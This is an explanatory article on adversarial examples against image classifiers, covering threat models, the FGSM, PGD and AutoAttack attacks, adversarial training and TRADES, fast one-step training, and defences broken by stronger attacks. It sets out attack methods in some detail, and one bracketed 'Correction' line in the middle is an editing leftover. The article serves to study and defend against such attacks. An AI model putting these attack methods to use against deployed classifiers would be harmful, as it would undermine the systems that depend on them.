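# Adversarial training as the default defence against adversarial examples, and whether to improve the data or the model

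## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes machine-learning classifiers harder to fool by training them on inputs that an attack has altered to make them fail. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat", "truck" and "frog". Adversarial training has been the standard defence against these altered inputs since about 2018, mainly for neural networks that classify images. It works only partly, and researchers disagree about whether further gains should come from more or better training images or from a better network.

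An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In images, the change is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks are vulnerable to such changes, and a network trained in the ordinary way has essentially no resistance. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network 28 layers deep and ten times the usual width, classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0% under attack.

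### What the attacker may do

A figure like that 0% means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change and what they know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer. The usual benchmarks count any wrong answer as a successful attack.

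For images, the attacker's capability nearly always means a limit on the size of the change. The image is a list x of colour values between 0 and 1, and the change is a list δ of the same length. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The attacker may use any δ whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget, as long as x + δ is still a valid image.

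Most robustness measurements use three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and each is 150,528 numbers at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's public leaderboard, adopts the usual budgets of 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for both CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

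The fractions arise because image files store colour as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change a stored value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can change every other value in the image by up to 8 at the same time. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could instead shift a single colour value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values, moving each by only about 2.3/255.

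Researchers choose these budgets so that the true label stays the same. The budgets are a convenience, and nobody expects a real attacker to stay within them. Carlini and colleagues grant that they match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, passing the test does not show that a model is safe in use.

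Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. A white-box attacker has the network, its weights and the details of the defence, while a black-box attacker has none of these. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of black-box attack. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and studies its outputs. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker trains a substitute network on the same data, attacks the substitute, and relies on the resulting images to fool the target as well.

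An attack does more damage when the attacker knows the network being attacked. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for modern adversarial training, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. Its adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step attack computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when it was computed on a copy with ordinary training.

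White-box testing is the norm because it permits the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues also cite a principle from cryptography, that a defender should assume the design will leak. Yang and colleagues object that white-box attacks usually do not apply in the real world. Both points seem right, so the standard figures describe robustness in a harsh case.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Both points hold, and the standard figures describe a harsh case."]

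Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every permitted δ. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because δ = 0 is always permitted.

Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget ε, so testing at a single ε gives only one point on a curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the curves for different defences cross. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, changing ε from its customary value moved 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

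### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier is the simplest case. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The true label is +1, so the output is correct.

Now let an attacker move each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice lowers the first and third values and raises the second, each by the full ε. The score then falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The prediction flips once 3.5ε exceeds 0.6, that is, once ε exceeds about 0.171. At ε = 0.2 the input becomes (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) and the score −0.1. (Under ℓ2 the worst fall is ε times the length of w, about 2.29, so the flip needs a budget of about 0.262.)

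A change of 0.171 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large, even though this input has only three values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that for a fixed ε, the possible change in the score grows with the number of input values. With n values and an average absolute weight of m, the score can move by up to εmn. That is about 96m for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255 and about 2,360m for an ImageNet image at ε = 4/255. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its upward and downward pushes mostly cancel. If all 3,072 weights for the CIFAR-10 image have size m, random shifts of ±8/255 typically move the score by about 1.7m.

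Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of digit images. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

It is less clear whether linearity also explains the weakness of deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they were linear enough. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted that assumption by finding that networks behave less linearly along the attack's direction than along a random one. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead: the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, so almost any picture is close to some image of the wrong class. The cause remains in dispute, but the linear argument did yield an attack that works on deep networks.

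### FGSM and PGD

That attack uses the loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x with true label y. Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss increases with each input value.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

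Here x′ is the altered image, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Every value with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. In the three-value example, the signs are (−1, +1, −1), which gives the worst change found above. On a deep network, FGSM is only an approximation, because the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss ε away.

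Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which returns any image that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of the original, and to the range from 0 to 1. Under ℓ2 the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change if it is longer than ε. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the region, and an evaluator may run it from several starts and keep the best result. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

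Mądry and colleagues ran these attacks on their CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255 and a PGD step size of 2/255. Accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network was the same each time, so the ten-point spread comes entirely from the attack.

They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The clustering supports the conjecture for the networks and loss function they examined, but PGD later failed badly against other defences.

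### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced such failures to two main causes. One is the fixed step size, which somebody may choose badly. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant, which makes the network look robust without changing any of its decisions.

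Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps. At set checkpoints it halves the step and goes back to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This takes the gap between the scores of the true class and a chosen wrong class and divides it by a spread among the top scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. The attack tries nine wrong classes.
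- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, where the PGD variants look for the highest loss within the budget. It too tries nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help. It uses only the output scores, so a vanishing gradient does not stop it.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. In Croce and Hein's tests, some attacks succeeded where others failed. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0% under targeted APGD-DLR. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, but accuracy fell to 39.99% under APGD-CE and to 20.44% under Square Attack, which uses no gradient.

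### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. An attack can show that the model is not robust on an image by finding one change that causes an error, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such change exists. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true value, because it includes any images on which the attack missed a working change. Computing the true value exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

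Published figures accordingly tend to drop as attacks improve. AutoAttack took a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no change within the budget alters the correct prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein report 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 93.32%, so the true value is known to within a percentage point. Such a narrow gap is unusual. Proofs often understate robustness badly, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind.

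An AutoAttack result does not show how far the attack is from the worst case. Scionis and colleagues assembled rival suites from a larger pool of attacks, and under ℓ∞ these matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences. Carlini and colleagues want an adaptive attack, designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works, which is more demanding than any fixed suite. A lead of a few tenths of a point on a standard test is weak evidence that one network is more robust than another.

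### Data-centric and model-centric defences

The labels for the two sides of the debate come from machine learning more broadly. *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes data-centric work as improving the data while holding the model fixed, the reverse of the usual practice, and treats the two approaches as complementary. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to robustness in *Exploiting the Potential of Datasets*. They kept the networks unchanged and rebuilt the training set without adding images.

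The line between data-centric and model-centric methods is not always clear. Yang and colleagues count the design of the loss function as model-centric, and *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (2022) likewise separates work on the dataset from work on the model structure or the loss. Adversarial training is harder to classify because it changes the images the network learns from, but computes those changes from the network during training. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that classifies it as data-centric, while Zhong and colleagues group it with methods that take the dataset as given.

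Defences divide more cleanly by what they alter. Data-centric defences change the training data, by adding real images, generating new ones or preparing the dataset in a special way, while model-centric defences change the network's architecture or computation. Adversarial training can accompany either, and most work of both kinds keeps it and changes other parts of the setup. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, keeps a standard adversarial training loss, adds between 1 million and 50 million generated images to CIFAR-10, and tests the result on both convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer type of architecture.

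## The adversarial training loop, step by step

Work on either side of the debate usually starts from the same training procedure, which Mądry and colleagues summed up in one formula:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, with the weights θ fixed, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that makes the loss on image x as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer looks for weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data (E stands for the average). Ordinary training is the same formula with a budget of zero.

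Min-max problems of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. The formula is attractive because it does not depend on a particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, every permitted change leaves the image correctly classified, however the attacker searches. In practice, training relies on PGD to approximate the inner maximum.

### One training step

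Training repeats these steps until the weights settle:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, typically between 128 and 2,048 images.
2. Add a random change within the budget to each image.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run about ten PGD steps on each image, raising the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
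5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, lowering the loss, and discard the attacked images.

Each attack has to be computed anew because it depends on the network's current weights. After an update, a change that used to fool the network may fail, and other changes may succeed. When an image returns in the next epoch (one pass over the training data), it gets a new random start and a new attack. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in running PGD from several starts per batch, as an evaluator might.

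### What the loop does to a linear classifier

The three-value classifier from the previous section shows how this changes the weights. On the input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4), the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) gave a score of 0.6, and the worst change at ε = 0.2 lowered it by 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7, enough to cause an error.

The weights (1, 0, 0.5) give a smaller clean score, 0.5, but the attacker can remove only 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the score stays positive at 0.2. The prediction flips at a budget of about 0.171 for the first set of weights and 0.333 for the second. Scaling the weights doesn't change these budgets, since doubling them all doubles both the score and the damage.

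A positive weight a on an input value xᵢ adds a·xᵢ to the clean score, and the attack subtracts a·ε, leaving a(xᵢ − ε). At ε = 0.2, each unit of positive weight adds 0.1 to the score under attack for the first value, nothing for the second and 0.2 for the third. A negative weight on the second value would lower the score. In a classifier with thousands of inputs, many weak cues may each add a little to the clean score but together let the attacker lower it a lot. Adversarial training therefore produces a classifier that relies less on many weak cues.

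Mądry and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small deep network for MNIST digits. Its first layer had 32 filters, but after adversarial training only three of them did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. The layer had become a set of thresholds on pixel brightness, and a pixel far enough below a threshold stays below it even after an attack, so it has no effect. The researchers then built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled these networks on every test image, so the features alone were not enough to explain the robustness.

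### Why the gradient at the attacked image is the right one

Step 4 treats the worst change δ as fixed when it computes the gradient, even though δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, justifies this.

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, and δ* for the change that attains it. If the loss has a continuous gradient in θ and δ* is the only maximiser, then

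∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

A small change in the weights may shift the worst δ slightly. But δ* already maximises the loss within the budget, so the shift has no first-order effect on the loss and does not contribute to the gradient.

The linear example confirms this. The worst-case score is w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|), and its gradient with respect to w is x − ε·sign(w) = (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), which is the attacked input. The gradient of the ordinary score on a fixed input is that input, so computing the gradient at the attacked input gives the same answer.

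Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the loss has kinks where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink, and this is probably the least serious problem.

Ties between maximisers cause more trouble, because a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose two changes to the input tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 1) and (−2, 1). A small step (−t, −t), against the first gradient, lowers the first loss by 2t but raises the second, and so the worst-case loss, by t. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses. Mądry and colleagues state that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction of descent,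 but their proof shows only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. When there are ties, it may not fall in the opposite direction.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a paper on text classifiers, describes how an update based on one adversarial example can therefore make the model less robust to other adversarial examples of the same input. The paper discusses combining the gradients from several adversarial examples instead. Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties also matter when steps have a finite length. Near-ties seem to be common, since the maxima that Mądry and colleagues found with PGD were far apart but had tightly clustered losses.

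PGD may also miss the maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a poor inner solution can give the outer problem a useless direction. For example, if the loss is θx² with x between −1 and 1 and θ = 1, the maxima are at x = ±1, where the gradient in θ is 1. At x = 0, the gradient in x is 0, so an attack that starts there stays there. The gradient in θ is also 0 at that point, so training does not change θ.

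*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a partial guarantee. It uses the gradient at the attacked image to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. If that amount is small enough, and the paper's other assumptions hold, training converges approximately. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) simply calls adversarial training a heuristic that has generally worked well.

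The practical evidence is that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' runs. However, they used PGD both to generate those images and to measure the loss, so the weaker the attack, the less a falling loss tells us. One-step training, discussed below, can fail completely while its training loss looks normal.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) changed the loss in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They first split the robust error, the share of inputs on which some permitted change causes a mistake, into the error on clean inputs and the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under twenty-step PGD, the clean error was 12.7% and the boundary error 41.5%, for a robust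 error of 54.2%.

The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + β · max_x′ D(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the clean image, and x′ is any image within the budget. D measures how much the two predictions differ, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

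Inside the loop, PGD now searches for the image that moves the prediction furthest, whatever the label. The second term doesn't involve the label, so we can also compute it on unlabelled images. If PGD started at x′ = x, it would not move, because D is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero, as at x = 0 in the example above. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by first adding a very small amount of Gaussian noise.

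The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) controls how heavily the loss penalises unstable predictions. At β = 0 the loss is the ordinary one. If β is very large, the loss is lowest for a network that gives every input the same answer, which makes its predictions perfectly stable but useless for classification.

Zhang and colleagues measured the range between these extremes with a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. At β = 5, robust accuracy was 50.6% and clean accuracy was 81.7%. As β rises, robust accuracy improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. The last step, from 4 to 5, added 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter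 of a point over the whole range.

With a larger network (WRN-34-10) and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9% compared with 87.3%.

### The usual recipe

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, combined TRADES with a set of training habits that later work has largely kept. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took over their approach and list the settings in full. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, the recipe is:

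| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack during training | PGD, 10 steps of 2/255 |
| Loss | TRADES with β = 5 |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 |
| Weight averaging | decay rate 0.995 |
| Optimiser | stochastic gradient descent, Nesterov momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 |
| Learning rate | cyclic schedule with cosine annealing, usually 0.2 |
| Network | WideResNet with SiLU (smooth) activations |

Ten steps of 2/255 can move a colour value by up to 20/255, so the attack can cross the whole permitted range, which is 16/255 wide, from any starting point. Wang and colleagues chose β according to the dataset, using 6 for SVHN (a set of house-number photographs) and 8 for TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes).

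Label smoothing softens the training targets by taking a tenth of the probability from the true class and spreading it evenly over all ten classes, so the target becomes 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The cyclic schedule varies the size of the weight updates and ends with very small ones.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights. After each update, the copy becomes 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times the current weights, so it is an average over roughly the last 200 updates. Researchers then test the network with the averaged weights.

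Weight averaging adds very little training time and can make a model much more robust. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with multi-step PGD and no extra data. Averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%, for about 1% more training time. A comparison between two defences can therefore be badly misleading if only one of them uses averaging.

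### Why it is expensive

Bartoldson and colleagues measure the compute used by one iteration in forward passes, where one forward pass means running a batch through the network once. An ordinary iteration uses about three forward passes' worth of compute, one for the forward pass itself and about two for the backward pass that computes the gradients.

Each PGD step in the attack takes a forward pass and a backward pass. This backward pass needs less compute than the one in ordinary training, about as much as a forward pass, because it computes only the gradient with respect to the image. Ten steps therefore take as much compute as 20 forward passes, and the clean prediction that TRADES compares against takes one more. The loss then takes two forward passes, on the clean and attacked images, and a backward pass through both that is equivalent to four. The total is 27 forward passes, or nine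 times the compute of an ordinary iteration.

The attack accounts for 21 of the 27 passes, so the obvious way to reduce the total is to take fewer attack steps. Counted the same way, TRADES with a single step would need 9 passes. Training on the attacked images alone, without the TRADES terms, would need 23 passes with ten steps and 5 with one.

### One-step shortcuts

Fast adversarial training is the general name for methods that avoid most of this cost. The simplest replaces PGD with a single FGSM step. Several variants try to make that step more reliable:

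- FGSM with a random start adds random noise within the budget before taking the step.
- N-FGSM uses noise from a wider range than the budget and does not clip the result.
- GradAlign penalises the network when its gradients at neighbouring points disagree, since FGSM works best when the gradient stays the same throughout the permitted region.
- NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images across a whole batch.
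- LIET removes label information during training.
- Free-AT keeps the same batch for several updates in a row and reuses gradient information to improve the attack as it goes.

Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them under the same conditions. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
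|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| Free-AT | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |

The best one-step methods come within half a point of multi-step training and take about 40% of the time, but they are less dependable. On CIFAR-100, NuAT fell to 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for multi-step PGD with averaging. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs.

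The table also makes the weakest methods look better than they are. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images during training, so for a run that later collapsed, the table reports a version from before the collapse.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Partway through one-step training, accuracy under PGD drops to about zero within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free* (2020). It differs from robust overfitting, a slower decline in robust test accuracy that also affects multi-step training.

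Mądry and colleagues had already seen this result in 2017. Their wide CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM examples, correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of FGSM examples and 0.0% of seven-step PGD examples. The network had plainly not become robust, since it did better on FGSM examples than on clean images. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of changes, which the network can learn to recognise.

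The inner maximisation in the min-max formula has failed because FGSM no longer finds a harmful change. The weight updates therefore lower the loss at a harmless point, and Danskin's argument no longer applies.

Wong, Rice and Kolter found that a random start helped, and that stopping early could save some failing runs. To detect failure, they measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that a random start does not solve the problem at larger budgets. They suggest that it helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and FGSM's linear approximation is better over shorter distances. In their tests, plain FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for training with ten-step PGD. *Prior-Guided Adversarial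 Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links it to abnormal adversarial examples, which fail to mislead the network but distort its decision boundary when it trains on them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares one-step changes to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that a network learns to associate with a particular answer. In this view, FGSM's single step allows too few directions of attack, while PGD explores more meaningful ones. The two explanations may be compatible, since each describes a network that has learned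 to recognise the attack.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights instead. In plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Over the 100 batches around the collapse, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM and PGD directions, which had been close, became unrelated. A running average of the weights kept its PGD accuracy at 44–46% throughout.

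Pan also interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along that line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Because the loss changes so little, training does almost nothing to pull the weights back. Weak tests also failed to detect the collapse, with accuracy under three-step PGD rising to 86%.

Most earlier remedies change the attack or the loss. *SORA* (2026), for example, describes methods that add noise, add a penalty or adapt the step size. Pan's remedy instead resets the weights. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, it replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. To keep the averaged weights robust, the method also needs a one-step loss that penalises differences between clean and attacked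 outputs.

Without the resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and the mean AutoAttack accuracy was 29.1%. With the resets, none of four runs collapsed, and the mean was 50.45%, almost the same as the 50.49% for multi-step PGD with weight averaging. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

Only one of the four runs triggered a reset, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. In the run that triggered one, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61%, but a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch and the run ended at 7.94%. Resets do not work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts there too. In one other run, robustness on the test images collapsed while PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, so checking held-out accuracy would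 not have caught the collapse.

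## How adversarial training became the default defence

Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for training and lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so researchers have looked hard for less demanding alternatives. They published many, some with better reported results than adversarial training. Adversarial training became the default mostly because these alternatives performed worse than reported when other people attacked them.

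### Defensive distillation

Distillation normally means training a small network to imitate a large one, using the large network's class probabilities as training labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a defence. Their method uses a temperature T, a number that divides the network's output scores before they become probabilities. A high T makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

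1. Train a "teacher" network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities that the teacher gives for each training image.
3. Train a distilled network of the same shape on those probabilities, also at T = 100.
4. Use the distilled network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% on one network. They also found that it shrank the gradients an attacker relies on by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distilled networks also withstood FGSM.

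Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence in the same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They made small changes to a standard attack and produced a wrong answer of their choice on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three new attacks. Against distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, all three succeeded on every image tested.

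The gradients are tiny because oversized scores cause a rounding problem. A network trained at T = 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger to make up for the division by T. At T = 1, the scores are no longer scaled down. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute scores for each image and found an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

Suppose an ordinary network gives the true class a score of 5 and each of nine other classes a score of 0. The true class then has a probability of about 94%, and the gradient is usable. If all the scores are 100 times larger, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. A 32-bit number cannot represent a value that small, so the gradient rounds to zero. The network still makes the same decisions, so it has the same adversarial examples.

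Dividing the scores by T again made one of the older attacks work again. It did not do the same for FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Distillation did raise the average ℓ2 change needed to reach the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10 from 0.17 to 0.36, but that is still well below the limit of 0.5 that benchmarks now use.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

The same kind of failure turned out to be common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe defences that leave the adversarial examples in place but make the gradient useless for finding them. PGD then finds nothing, and its failure looks like robustness. They call this obfuscated gradients, and they found three ways in which a defence can cause it:

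- **Shattered gradients** come from steps such as rounding. A defence called thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.65. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though moving from 0.69 to 0.71 changes a digit.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness during classification, for example when the defence resizes each image at random. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
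- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long computations, for example when the defence repeatedly adjusts the image before classifying it. The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on its way back through all the steps.

Athalye and colleagues showed how an attacker can get past each of these obstacles. If the defence uses rounding, the attacker runs it unchanged but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If the defence runs a long computation, the attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through that computation.

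They then examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proving it.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 5% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0.005, ℓ2 (normalised) | 0% |
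| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005, ℓ2 (normalised) | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015, ℓ∞ | 15% |

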